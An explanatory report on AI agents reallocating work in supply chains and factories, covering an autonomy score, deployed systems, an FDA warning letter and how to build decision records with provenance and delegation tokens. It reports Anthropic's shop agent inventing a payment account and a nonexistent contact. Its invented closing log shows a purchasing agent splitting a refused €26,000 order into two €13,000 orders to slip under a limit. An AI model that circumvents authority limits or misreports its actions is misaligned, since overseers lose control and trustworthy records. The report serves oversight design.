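In a supply chain, one company's sensible decision can cause trouble for another. Researchers often study this with the beer distribution game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory supply beer to customers. Each week, the first three decide how much to order from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how much to brew. Holding stock costs money, and owing beer to a customer (a backlog) costs more.

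Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive, so a company that runs short tends to order again before the first delivery comes and may be left with too much stock when demand falls. Its supplier mistakes the inflated order for real demand and inflates its own. The swings in orders grow with each step away from the customer, which is known as the bullwhip effect. Something similar could happen if several manufacturers' agents reacted to the same late shipment within minutes.

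Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, played a ten-week version of the supply chain game in which a language-model agent ran each company. Every company started with 16 units. Customers asked for 4, 8, 12, 8, 4, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 8 units in successive weeks. An order took two weeks to reach the supplier, and the goods took two more to arrive. Stock cost €1 per unit and backlog €2. The agents could not see one another's data.

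These settings leave the retailer's agent little control. An order placed in week 1 arrives in week 5 at the earliest, and by the end of week 4 customers have asked for 32 units. Unless other goods were already on their way at the start, the retailer owes 8 units after week 3 and 16 after week 4, whatever its agent does. If the game charges costs at the end of each week, the first four weeks cost the retailer €64, with €12 and €4 for stock in weeks 1 and 2 and €16 and €32 for backlog in weeks 3 and 4. Orders placed after week 6 arrive after the game ends, so only the first six of the retailer's ten orders can affect its own deliveries.

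Information about what customers bought in week 1 reaches the factory in week 7 or later, because it has to pass through three companies' orders. Until then, the factory receives only orders that reflect other agents' guesses.

### A score for autonomy

Trumpler and colleagues used the game to test a way of measuring autonomy, or how independently an agent works. They distinguish autonomy from authority, the decisions an agent is permitted to make. An agent with a €20,000 spending limit can be highly autonomous within that limit, or it can ask about every purchase.

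The score counts tasks. If an agent works on *N* tasks and created *N*<sub>I</sub> of them itself, its initiative rate is *N*<sub>I</sub>/*N*. If it consulted a person about *N*<sub>C</sub> of them, its consultation rate is *N*<sub>C</sub>/*N*. The autonomy score combines the two:

autonomy score = *w*<sub>1</sub> × (*N*<sub>I</sub>/*N*) + *w*<sub>2</sub> × (1 − *N*<sub>C</sub>/*N*)

The weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are non-negative and add up to 1. The score runs from 0, for an agent that only receives tasks and asks about all of them, to 1, for one that creates all its tasks and never asks.

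Suppose an agent receives three goals, creates seven more tasks and consults a person about eight of the ten. Its initiative rate is 0.7 and its consultation rate is 0.8. With equal weights, the score is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.45. A regulated company that cares more about consultation might set *w*<sub>1</sub> = 0.2 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = 0.8, which gives 0.14 + 0.16 = 0.30. With those weights reversed, the same behaviour scores 0.60. Two companies can therefore compare scores only if they use the same weights. Trumpler and colleagues do not state which weights they used in the game.

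The score counts all tasks equally, which is a more serious weakness. An agent that asks a person about one purchase among ten tasks has a consultation rate of 0.1. If it splits its remaining work into smaller tasks, for a total of 20, the rate falls to 0.05, although the person decides as much as before. An order for 500 housings also counts no more than a stock query. Weighting tasks by value or by how hard they are to reverse would make the score more useful for oversight.

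Even so, the score is easy to compute from records of tasks and consultations, and Trumpler and colleagues recommend monitoring it throughout an agent's lifecycle. If an agent went from asking about one task in five to one in 50 after a change of model, a manager would have good reason to find out why.

### What 240 games showed

The researchers varied the agent's instructions across five levels, from the lowest, where the user was to be in charge at all times, to the highest, where the user could only watch. They changed the level for one company at a time while keeping the other three at the middle level, and ran each combination of company and level 12 times, for a total of 240 games.

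The instructions had less effect than one might expect. Scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, but the mean was 0.83 and only a few games had low scores. Telling an agent to leave decisions to the user evidently does not reliably make it do so.

| Company | Mean cost | Change in cost per point of autonomy score | *p* | Mean fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€196 | 0.167 | 82% |
| Distributor | €211 | −€211 | 0.028 | 57% |
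| Wholesaler | €190 | +€60 | 0.573 | 64% |
| Retailer | €157 | +€68 | 0.018 | 29% |

The third column gives the slope of a fitted line. The autonomy score has a full range of one point, so a smaller step is easier to interpret. A rise of 0.1 was associated with a cost about €21 lower for the distributor and about €7 higher for the retailer. The *p*-value is the probability of a slope at least this steep if autonomy and cost were unrelated. Of the four companies, only the distributor and the retailer had significant slopes at the usual threshold of 0.05. More autonomous retailers also had a lower fill rate (*p* = 0.030), while the other companies showed no significant relationship.

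In a regression on all the data, Trumpler and colleagues found that the slope rose by about €110 with each step towards the customer (*p* = 0.015). They suggest that companies far from the customer receive more distorted information and gain from planning on their own initiative, whereas a retailer may overreact. They conclude that firms could allow more autonomy upstream and should keep closer human control downstream.

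The evidence for this is thin. With four tests of cost, a common correction for multiple testing lowers the significance threshold to 0.0125, and neither of the two significant results would meet it. The combined regression does not have this problem in the same form, but the researchers appear to have chosen it after seeing the four slopes. Autonomy also accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in cost, even for the distributor and the retailer. The retailer's costs depend heavily on the shortage that the settings make almost unavoidable.

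The simulated human is a bigger problem for the conclusion about oversight. Whenever an agent asked for a consultation, a simple function returned "approved". The researchers chose this design to count requests without influencing the agents' actions, so the simulated human never refused an order, corrected a number or supplied a fact the agent lacked. The study therefore measures how often agents ask for a consultation but cannot measure how useful a human's answer would be. The higher costs of autonomous retailers also cannot be due to the absence of human corrections, because the less autonomous retailers received none either.

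Cause and effect could even be reversed for the distributor. An agent with a growing backlog and confusing orders may consult more often. The game would then have a high cost and a low autonomy score, and the fitted line would make autonomy appear to save money. Trumpler and colleagues did find more consultation upstream, which they attribute to uncertainty. Comparing the five levels of instruction directly would avoid this problem, because the researchers set those levels.

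A better test of oversight would vary the simulated user's answers. For example, the user could reject any order above twice the recent average, or reject orders at random, and the researchers could compare the costs with those under automatic approval. They could also give the user information that the agents lack, such as a warning that demand is seasonal. Because the simulated user is a function, these tests would still leave out the delay and fatigue of real supervisors.

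### Agents that agree on orders

Agents in a supply chain can also share information and agree on orders. *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024) develops several frameworks for this kind of consensus-seeking and tests them in a setting that produces the bullwhip effect. Each agent still sees only part of the chain but receives insights from its neighbours. The researchers report that this significantly reduced both total cost and the bullwhip effect compared with traditional restocking policies.

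The result is plausible, since the bullwhip effect comes largely from companies misreading one another's orders. But a fixed restocking formula is a modest baseline, and beating it does not show that the agents would outperform a good planner with the same information. The total cost can also fall while one company pays more. In a real supply chain, that company would want to know what its agent had disclosed and agreed to, and on whose authority.

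Trumpler and colleagues list another simulation, by Maitra (2026), which compares autonomous agents with simple decision rules on profit, service level and use of warehouse space, which are also economic outcomes. A simulation could also measure how many of the agents' orders a reviewer can trace to a reason and a person, because the simulator contains the correct answer for each order.

### From simulation to a live plant

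Experiments like these are better at showing how agents fail than how often. One run showed that a digital twin can approve the wrong priority rule, and that finding will hold in a live plant that translates requests in the same way. Success rates transfer less well. If an agent succeeds in ten runs out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. A company would need about 300 runs without a failure to show, at the same confidence level, that the rate is below 1%. At 20 reallocations a day, a 1% failure rate would still mean one failure every five days on average.

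Researchers also choose which faults to simulate. A simulated conveyor segment fails completely and stays broken, whereas a real one may slip only when it is cold. Lim and colleagues assume that the system can observe every safety-relevant event and that the available machines can make the requested product. Both assumptions may fail when a cell breaks down, a truck is late and a supplier record is out of date. In the review by Henkel and colleagues, the most frequent limitation was limited generalisation and real-world validity, with 44 of 308 mentions.

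The accuracy of the digital twin sets another limit. In eight simulation runs by Ko and Lin, an average of 97.5% of the checked instruments per run lay within six centimetres of their target. This figure describes virtual robots, which nobody has compared with physical ones. For a brake housing, where a bore may be off by only a few hundredths of a millimetre, a digital twin would need measured data from the actual fixtures and machines. Checks that all use the same inaccurate twin will share its error, so passing several of them can look like stronger evidence than it is.

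Some of these results may already be too pessimistic. The factory experiments used GPT-5 and fairly small models that run on a company's own computers, and more capable models might translate requests better or leave a loop sooner. But a new model can also fail in new ways, so a company that replaces its agents' model should repeat the tests before relying on the old results.

In *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026) review the use of language models in manufacturing control, assessing reported performance, formal guarantees and engineering maturity separately. They conclude that controllers consisting only of language models have not yet been shown to match agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error, in decentralised, safety-critical control with strict time limits. They note that this reflects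 current evidence and does not prove that they cannot. In the proposed architecture, language models interpret requests and plan, trained agents coordinate the machines, and an independently assured layer governs execution. This division would also be sensible for the brake-housing company, because the component that interprets a supplier's email would no longer be able to start a cut.

These experiments left out many of the company's difficulties. None of the factory prototypes included an outside supplier, a customer's approval, a purchase price or an authority limit. The beer game has separate companies, but they exchange beer without contracts or drawings. Researchers could add these features with little effort, for instance by giving one supplier an outdated approval and counting how often agents order from it.

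Köhle and colleagues suggest a more cautious use of their agents. The agents would write a sequence of commands and test it in the simulation instead of controlling machines directly, and an engineer would review the program before it went to the plant. This fits change control well because a named engineer approves a fixed program. But the company would lose much of the speed that made agents attractive. When a cell fails at 02:10, either an engineer has to be available or somebody must have already approved a program for that failure.

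## What deployed systems, surveys and incidents show

Agents have allocated work in real factories since the 1990s, although examples were rare for a long time. Early in that decade, agents for the paint booths at a General Motors truck plant in Fort Wayne, Indiana, bid for the trucks each booth would paint. The best-known successor was a DaimlerChrysler machining line in Stuttgart. Many of the larger systems that companies describe today are in retail and freight, and the companies publish far more about speed and savings than about approvals or logs.

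### DaimlerChrysler's machining line

In *An Agent-based Approach to the Control of Flexible Production Systems* (2001), Stefan Bussmann and Klaus Schild described the Stuttgart line, which made cylinder heads. Each part had an agent that invited machines to bid for its next operation. A machine's bid reflected how much work it had already accepted. If the conveyor after a machine was blocked, the machine stopped taking parts and the agents sent them elsewhere. DaimlerChrysler built the line as a bypass to an existing one, which presumably limited the damage if the agents failed.

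The procedure resembles the contract net, but the decisions were much narrower than those in the brake-housing case. Every bidder was a machine that the company had installed for this product, and no agent could spend money or choose a supplier. A reviewer could have answered most questions from a stored list of bids.

Few manufacturers followed with agent-based systems of their own. In *Industrial Adoption of Agent-Based Technologies* (2005), Vladimír Mařík and Duncan McFarlane wrote that the reasons included higher initial costs and the difficulty of guaranteeing a system's performance when its behaviour emerges from many local decisions. A plant that makes one stable product also gains little from machines that can take over each other's work.

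### Whether Walmart's agents reroute shipments

*Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* (2026), an article on vendor contracts by the law firm Foley, also claims that Walmart uses agents to replenish stock and reroute shipments across its fulfilment network. The article gives no source, but Walmart's own publications support part of the claim.

*Walmart's U.S. Supply Chain Playbook Goes Global* (Walmart, 2025) describes Self-Healing Inventory, a system that detects surplus stock in Mexico and automatically redirects it to the stores that need it most. Walmart credits the system with savings of more than $55 million but does not give the period, the baseline or the number of transfers that employees reversed.

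Walmart lists Self-Healing Inventory separately from its "Agentic AI Tools", even though the system acts on its own. The tools that Walmart calls agentic mostly advise employees, answering their questions about missing items and recommending next steps.

*Inside the AI network orchestrating Walmart's fastest holiday deliveries yet* (Walmart, 2025) describes separate home-delivery agents for routing, driver assignment, order density and timing. These agents automatically rebalance the work if a new order arrives nearby or road conditions change during a trip. Other agents choose the store or fulfilment centre that supplies each order. Walmart promises to keep people "in the loop" but does not specify which changes they approve.

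Employees appear to have a larger role during sudden disruptions. Indira Uppuluri, Walmart's head of supply chain technology, told CIO Dive (2026) that in a fire, for example, the systems propose actions and employees implement them. Her teams also use digital twins to test how the network would respond to closures and transport delays. An outside consultant in Fortune (2025) used the phrase "reroute shipments on the fly" to describe current AI in general, not Walmart's systems specifically.

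Walmart's software reroutes goods without waiting for a person, at least for surplus stock in Mexico and for orders on their way to customers. Foley's wider claim may also be true, but these sources do not establish it. The division of labour makes sense, because one misdirected pallet costs little, whereas the response to a warehouse fire can commit hundreds of lorries. It may not last, as Walmart now describes many of its AI assistants as "on a clear path toward greater autonomy".

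### Whether agents handle 40% of Flexport's forwarding

Flexport is a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport and customs clearance for other businesses. Foley claims, again without a source, that agents autonomously manage about 40% of its forwarding operations. *Agentic AI in Supply Chain*, a blog post by the voice-agent vendor CallSphere, gives the same figure and adds that the share was 8% in January 2025. The post attributes the 40% figure to a Flexport announcement of March 2026, but its sources section is empty.

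Flexport's own statements from that period make the figure hard to believe. In a February press release, Flexport (2026) announced agents for auditing customs entries and filling containers, but did not mention 40%. The Loadstar reported that its chief executive, Ryan Petersen, told a shipping conference he was pushing teams to build agents quickly, and stressed that Flexport's own people solve problems on the ground from more than 40 offices. TBPN Digest's *Flexport CEO Ryan Petersen declares 'code red' on AI* (2026), a summary of a 24 March interview, reports that agents did most of people's tasks only in proofs of concept run by small teams. In the autumn, Flexport still described its autonomous platform as something it was building.

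It is also unclear what the 40% is a percentage of. If agents perform 20 of the 50 tasks in each shipment, they do 40% of the tasks, but a person may still work on every shipment. A claim that agents handle 40% of shipments from start to finish would be much stronger. Unless Flexport confirms and defines the figure, a manufacturer should not treat it as evidence that autonomous forwarding has become normal.

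There is better support for Flexport's customs auditor, which reviews every entry before it goes to the government. Staff previously rechecked about 5% of entries. Petersen told The Loadstar that the error rate fell from 1.8% to 0.2%. This is the company's own figure, and if Flexport relies on the auditor to count the remaining errors, it leaves out any the auditor misses. Such an auditor might detect that two documents give different origins for a casting, but not that a supplier had changed foundries without updating either document.

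Flexport's agent for filling containers comes closer to reallocation. It looks for shipments going in the same direction at the same time and pools them. The customer chooses whether to favour cost, speed or emissions, and Flexport carries out the plan "while still giving companies control". That phrase could mean that customers approve each plan or only that they choose the objective.

Customers' own agents can now make bookings too. Newsroom America's *Flexport Opens Its Freight Platform to AI Agents With MCP* (2026), based on a company announcement, reports that all clients can connect agents such as Claude and ChatGPT to Flexport through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that gives language models access to other software. An agent can book at a previously negotiated rate and return a booking ID without anyone opening the platform. The clothing company Suitsupply uses the connection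 with Claude to book, track and analyse freight.

The booking ID lets a reviewer match Flexport's records with the customer's, and tracing would require both. If a customer's agent booked air freight by mistake, Flexport's records would show a valid booking at an agreed rate, and any trace of the mistake would be with the customer or the model vendor.

### A dozen agents for one quote

In an October 2026 press release, C.H. Robinson, another freight company, describes a more clearly multi-agent system, in which one shipping task can require more than a dozen agents. To price a shipment from Shanghai, one agent works out which of the city's two ports the customer means. Another checks terminal fees every day on websites and in emails. If the customer has not named a port, other agents can suggest one, along with an inland route by truck, rail or barge.

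The company reports more than 80,000 quotes for over 3,600 customers. Air freight quotes used to take a day and ocean freight quotes two to three days; both now take two to three minutes. The company first offered the system in 2025 to customers in the United States and Canada, for ocean freight too small to fill a container, and has since extended it to full containers, air cargo and customers in other regions.

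A customer still has to accept the quote, which is a form of prior approval. But a customer who sees a price and a route probably cannot tell whether an agent misread a terminal fee, and a single misreading could affect many quotes before anyone noticed. Bookings need closer attention because they commit cargo to a ship. The company says that AI "has begun to manage" the thousands of booking requests it receives each week. It claims to have gained speed "without sacrificing human oversight", but does not say who checks a booking before it goes out.

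| System | What the software does | Part played by people | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus stock in Mexico | Redirects supply to other stores | Not described | Walmart |
| Home delivery | Adjusts routes and driver assignments | "In the loop" | Walmart |
| Sudden disruptions | Proposes actions | Employees implement them | Walmart executive, to CIO Dive |
| Customs entries | Checks each entry before filing | Experts set guardrails | Flexport and its chief executive |
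| Freight bookings by customers' agents | Books at a negotiated rate | Customer connects the agent and agrees the rate | Flexport, through Newsroom America |
| Freight quotes | Chooses a route and sets a price | Customer accepts or declines | C.H. Robinson |

Every entry in the table comes from the company that runs the system or from one of its executives. The booking ID is the only identifier in these accounts that a reviewer could follow from one system to another. Few businesses publish their log formats, so the companies may well keep detailed logs that these accounts don't mention. But an outsider cannot tell whether Walmart could explain a particular transfer a year later or name the person who set the limits for it.

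### What vendors and surveys add

Software vendors describe a more advanced situation. In the World Economic Forum article *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) write that the cycle from detecting a disruption to acting on it once took days and "can now close in minutes". Metzger is head of industry AI at SAP, a large vendor of ERP software, and the passage names no company that works this way, so it is best read as a vendor's claim about what is possible.

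In the same article, Gieger and Metzger sensibly recommend that decision records be auditable and that companies define in advance when an agent needs approval. They also warn that companies with similar data and software could all turn to the same suppliers at once, which resembles the surge in orders in the beer game. The freight-software vendor project44 likewise argues that businesses need agents that do the right thing and can document it. Neither recommendation is evidence that companies already keep such records.

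A director at Wiliot takes the opposite view in TechRadar's *AI agents shouldn't run your supply chain* and would use agents mainly as advisers. The director argues that supply decisions often depend on facts that no system contains, such as a delay that a buyer tolerates because of a delicate negotiation. This is a good point, but more sensing technology, which the article recommends and Wiliot sells, would not supply those facts. If S2's sales manager had warned a buyer by telephone that the firm was short of inspectors, the brake-housing agents would not have known.

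Surveys differ widely on how common agents appear to be. Deloitte cites an April 2025 IBM study in which more than half of the supply chain executives surveyed reported "deploying AI agents to automate workflows". Deloitte doesn't say how many executives were surveyed or what they were asked. An executive whose company uses a tool to draft emails to suppliers could truthfully report deploying agents.

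McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries in June and July 2025. Of these, 23% said their organisation was scaling an agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it had begun to experiment with agents. In any single business function, no more than 10% reported scaling them. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so "more than half" and "no more than 10%" can both be accurate. Adoption has probably risen since.

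Forecasts of spending are even less informative about autonomy, because they include software even if the buyer leaves its agents switched off. Gieger and Metzger cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that spending on supply chain software with agentic capabilities will grow from less than $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion by 2030.

None of these figures covers approval or logging. Researchers could ask companies how many orders or shipments an agent changed last month before any employee had approved the change. They could then ask each company to pick one of those changes at random and reconstruct it, including the name of the person who gave the agent authority to make it. Asking whether a company has an oversight policy is easier to answer, but a company can have a policy and still be unable to explain any of its agents' reallocations.

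### Nike's planning failure

In 2000–2001, before this generation of agents, Nike had a failure with i2 Technologies software it had installed to forecast demand and plan production. According to Christopher Koch's *Nike Rebounds* (*CIO* magazine, 2004), the system called for thousands more Air Garnett shoes and thousands fewer Air Jordans than customers wanted. Nike put the lost sales at about $100 million.

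Koch attributes the problems mostly to integration. Nike had customised the software heavily and connected it to older systems that stored data in different formats. The software ran slowly and often crashed, and staff had to move data between programs by hand. Nike and i2 disagreed in public about who was at fault.

Later accounts of the case add that the software deleted order data after six to eight weeks, so planners could no longer see what they had asked each factory to make. Nike ordered many shoes months in advance, so the data could disappear before the shoes arrived. Logs kept only for the AI Act's six-month minimum could also be deleted before the goods they relate to arrive. People who had worked on the project could still explain in general terms why it failed, but an investigator would have needed the deleted data to trace a particular wrong order back to the forecast behind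 it.

### The FDA's letter to Purolea

On 2 April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. It was the agency's first warning letter relating to AI, according to *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*. AI was far from the only problem. ISPE, an association for pharmaceutical engineering, reports that inspectors who visited the company in October 2025 found insects, dirt and leaves in the manufacturing areas.

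The owner told the inspectors that she had used AI agents to write the company's drug specifications, procedures and master production records to help it comply with FDA rules. The inspectors also pointed out that the company had not validated its production process before distributing its products. According to The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*, the company replied that its agent had never said this was required.

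The FDA held the company responsible even though its AI agent had given no warning. In its letter, quoted in AGG's *Won't Get Fooled Again*, the FDA requires the company to review AI-generated documents for accuracy and compliance. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes the fault as relying too heavily on AI without adequate quality control oversight. The company has since stopped making drugs.

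The inspectors could tell from the company's records and premises that validation and testing were missing, but they learned about the agents because the owner told them. If the owner hadn't, the warning letter might have cited the same inadequate documents without mentioning AI. The number of warning letters that mention agents will therefore probably understate how often agents write such records. Purolea's agents wrote documents and did not move production, but the regulator would be unlikely to accept the same excuse from a manufacturer whose agents had ordered from an unapproved supplier.

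### A purchasing agent with a public log

*Project Vend* (2025), a report by the AI developer Anthropic, gives an unusually full public account of a much smaller case. One of the company's Claude models ran a shop in its office for about a month. The agent looked for suppliers, chose the stock and set prices, while people did the physical work. After a customer asked for a tungsten cube, it bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. It also said it had discussed restocking with a person who did not exist.

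Anthropic could reconstruct what happened and on which day from the agent's messages and notes, but it could not fully explain why the agent had become so confused. Even a nearly complete decision record may therefore show what an agent did without showing the cause.

In a second phase, Anthropic added an agent to act as the shop's chief executive and impose financial discipline. This agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were versions of Claude, so the result fits the earlier concern that a second agent built on the same model makes a weak approver. Newer models might do better, and results from a small office shop may not apply to a factory.

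### Why few public failures prove little

None of these cases is a failure of multi-agent reallocation. Foley's article describes several hypothetical examples of such failures, including duplicated demand data that leads to excess orders and a detour that exposes temperature-sensitive goods to extreme heat or cold.

Even if there were no public cases, that would be weak evidence of safety. Companies have no general duty to disclose a bad purchase order. In a company's accounts, an agent's mistake may look like ordinary excess stock or a high freight bill, and a customer with a defective part will blame the supplier. A company that finds the cause has good reasons to keep it quiet, especially if it is arguing with a vendor about who should pay. Outsiders also don't know how many reallocations agents make, so they couldn't turn a count of failures into a rate.

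A failure becomes public only if the company notices it, attributes it to the agents and discloses it. If, for illustration, the chances of these steps were 50%, 20% and 5%, the chance of any one failure becoming public would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one in 200. With 100 independent failures, the chance of no public report would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%.

Better decision records would mainly change the second step, attribution. If companies could attribute 80% of the failures they noticed, each failure would have a 2% chance of becoming public, and the probability that none of 100 failures became public would fall to about 13%. A lack of reports would therefore be considerably stronger evidence that failures are rare if companies could trace their agents' decisions than if they could not.

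## What a decision record must contain and how to build it

A company can decide what its agents should log by listing the questions an investigator would ask about the cracked housing a year later. Most techniques for storing the answers are well established. The harder part is keeping the answers connected as a task passes from a person to an orchestrator, then to another agent and finally to a supplier.

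### Nine questions and their fields

| Question | Field in the decision record |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Identity and version of the agent |
| What was it running on? | Version of the model, the instructions and the policy in force |
| What did it know? | The inputs, as the agent read them at the time |
| What else could it have done? | The options it rejected, with bids or scores |
| What did it try to do? | The action it requested |
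| What happened? | The action that the receiving system carried out |
| What allowed it to act? | The authority it used, including any limit |
| Who gave it that authority? | The accountable person |
| Why was it working on this? | The parent task |

General advice on AI logs covers the first half of this table better than the second. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for heads of information security, recommends recording the user or agent, the model version, policy settings, inputs, outputs, tool calls and handoffs. It does not list rejected options or the person who granted the authority. Security teams mostly want to know who gained access to a system and what they did there. The agent had permission to access the system for the S2 orders, so the question is who authorized it to buy.

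*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a fuller log that includes an agent's goals, plans, intended tool calls, confidence scores and outcomes. When an action needs human approval, the log also shows whether the person approved, modified or denied it. Goals and plans help a reviewer follow what happened, although a model's stated reasons may not be the cause of its choice.

Several of the fields are easy to get wrong. The input field has to store a copy of what the agent read, because somebody may correct S2's supplier entry the next morning, and a link would then lead to the corrected version. The model field needs an exact version, since vendors sometimes offer a general name that points to a newer model every few months. The policy field also needs an exact version. If the company changed its limit from €20,000 per order to €20,000 per night, a record containing only "within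 limit" would not show which limit applied.

Rejected options are easy to log for a contract net agent, but a language model may not have evaluated any alternatives. In that case, the field for rejected options should be empty, and nobody should fill it later by asking the model which alternatives it evaluated.

A decision record needs separate fields for the requested action and the executed action, preferably filled in by different systems. The agent can log its request, but the ERP system or the machine should log the result. Anthropic's shop agent and the simulated conveyor both reported things that had not happened. For physical steps, the best evidence is a sensor reading that neither the agent nor the machine's controller can overwrite.

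### Parent and child identifiers

Every task needs its own identifier and the identifier of the task that led to it. If the orchestrator opens task T1 and gives part of it to a purchasing agent as T1.2, a reviewer who finds T1.2 can trace it back to T1. FIPA's conversation identifier does this within a negotiation but, as described earlier, does not specify how to handle nested negotiations.

Software engineers already have a method for this, which they use to follow a web request through many servers. Under the W3C's Trace Context standard, each message carries one identifier for the whole trace and another for the step that sent it. The receiving program creates a new identifier for its own step and stores the sender's as the parent. Agents could use the same scheme with little change. Companies often keep only a sample of their web traces to save space, but decision records need every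 trace, because a one-in-a-hundred sample would probably have missed the S2 orders.

A parent identifier can safely appear in many logs only if knowing it gives nobody access. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) examines Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google that more than 150 organisations have adopted for passing tasks between agents. A2A conversations share a context identifier that has no owner, and any authenticated program that obtains a valid one may be able to read the history or add misleading material to it.

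### Delegation from a person to the acting agent

The chain of tasks shows why an agent was working on something, but not whether it was allowed to. The record therefore also needs a chain of authority that begins with a person. A2A does not supply one because, according to Lotfi and Karim, it establishes identity only for each connection, so an agent can identify only its immediate caller. When an agent passes a task on, the next authorization request includes neither the original person's identity nor the history of delegation.

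They point to an existing internet standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), that can carry this history. A token here is a signed digital pass issued by an authorization server. In the brake-housing company, the exchange could work as follows.

1. A manager signs a standing grant that sets out what the orchestrator may do, up to what value and until when.
2. When the orchestrator needs to act, the server issues a short-lived token. It names the manager as the person on whose behalf the orchestrator acts, and the orchestrator as the current actor.
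3. The orchestrator gives a subtask to the purchasing agent, which exchanges the token for a new one. The new token still names the manager but has the purchasing agent as the current actor, with the orchestrator nested inside as the previous one.
4. The ERP system checks the signature, the manager's authority and the current actor, and stores the token's identifier with the order.

Under the standard, earlier actors in the nested list are for information only, and the receiving system must not use them to decide on access. This is acceptable for an audit because the reviewer wants the history. The server's signature shows that the server issued the token, but not that the manager understood the grant or that anyone was supervising at 02:10.

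Agents also need their own identities. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, warn that if an agent uses a person's login, nobody can tell its actions from that person's in any later log. They work for Aurite AI, which develops controls for agents, and describe its system. The platform observes what program is running and where, and uses this to issue a credential that expires within minutes. The policy check uses the identity proved by the connection, so an agent cannot choose its own name by writing it in a message.

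Each step in the chain should pass on no more authority than the step before, but this is not enough for money. Suppose a manager grants the orchestrator €20,000 for the night, and the orchestrator gives two purchasing agents €20,000 each. Neither agent has more than its parent, yet together they can spend €40,000. If *L* is the limit in the original grant and *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, … are the amounts that any agent has committed under it, the system has to check that

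*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + … ≤ *L*

before each new order. With a nightly limit, the first S2 order would have left €7,000, and the ERP system would have refused the second.

Lotfi and Karim consider this the most fundamental problem in securing agents, because a series of permitted actions can break a rule that no single action breaks. In one of their examples, an agent managing a mobile network gradually lowers the priority of emergency services. Each step passes its local check, but the network fails to restore the service within the required time.

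### Entities, activities and agents

PROV, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted in 2013, offers a standard vocabulary for such records. It has three main types of object. An entity is a thing, such as a drawing or a purchase order. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. In PROV, an agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, including a person, a company or a program.

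The S2 orders translate into PROV quite naturally:

- placing the orders *used* S2's bid and its supplier entry;
- the two orders *were generated by* that activity;
- the activity *was associated with* the purchasing agent;
- the purchasing agent *acted on behalf of* the orchestrator, which *acted on behalf of* the manager.

Because these statements form a graph, a reviewer can search it in either direction. Searching backwards from a cracked housing leads to the manager. Searching forwards from S2's outdated approval finds every order that relied on it, and so every part that may need inspection. The forward search is slow in an ordinary log sorted by time.

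PROV has no built-in field for a spending limit, and a refused order takes some care to record because it is an activity that generated no order. The company would have to define how to record both and agree on the definitions with any partner that reads the records. PROV also does not check whether statements are true. If an agent uses an old drawing but records that it used the current one, the graph will be wrong even though it is well formed.

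### Joining decisions to products

The forward search reaches actual parts only if the decision record and the product records share an identifier. For the 700 housings at cell B, this can be the production order number. The MES stores that number with the machine, the time and the serial number or batch of each part, so the decision record only has to include it too.

For S2, the link crosses a company boundary. Companies can exchange data about events involving goods using EPCIS, a standard from GS1, the organisation behind most retail barcodes. Each event describes what the goods were, and when, where and why something happened to them. A "transformation event" could show that S2 turned a certain lot of castings into a certain lot of housings, and include the purchase order number.

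In EPCIS, "why" covers only the business step, such as shipping or inspecting, and related documents such as the purchase order. The purchase order number therefore has to lead to the decision record. The company could also add a decision identifier to the order. If the identifier were a random number, S2 would learn nothing from it about competing bids.

The join is only as precise as the product data. If S2 engraves a serial number on each housing, the company can connect one cracked part with one order. If S2 machines both orders as a single lot of 500, the company can trace the part only to the lot, which includes both orders.

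### The brake-housing night in nine entries

The following log is invented, like the case itself, and assumes that an agent tried a single order first. The current drawing is revision D. A full record would have perhaps 40 entries, including every call for bids and every reply.

| No. | Time | Who or what acted | Event | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 Sept., 09:12 | A. Brandt, operations manager | Signs grant G31: the orchestrator may move work and place orders of up to €20,000 each | – |
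| 2 | 02:10:08 | MES | Reports that the machining cell has failed, with 1,200 housings due at 18:00 | – |
| 3 | 02:10:20 | Orchestrator, version 4.2 | Opens task T1, "keep the 18:00 delivery", under G31 | 2 |
| 4 | 02:11:02 | Orchestrator | Moves 700 housings to cell B and gives the other 500 to the purchasing agent as T1.2 | 3 |
| 5 | 02:12:10 | Purchasing agent, version 2.7 | Chooses S2 (500 housings at €52, by 16:00) and rejects S3 (€49, by 20:00). Reads S2's supplier entry: "approved", no revision given | 4 |
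| 6 | 02:12:41 | Purchasing agent | Requests one order for €26,000; the ERP system refuses it as above the limit | 5 |
| 7 | 02:13:05 | Purchasing agent | Requests two orders for €13,000 each | 6 |
| 8 | 02:13:09 | ERP system | Creates orders 8841 and 8842 through the night planner's account | 7 |
| 9 | 07:30:00 | S2 | Reports the first cut for order 8841, lot L77, to drawing revision C | 8 |

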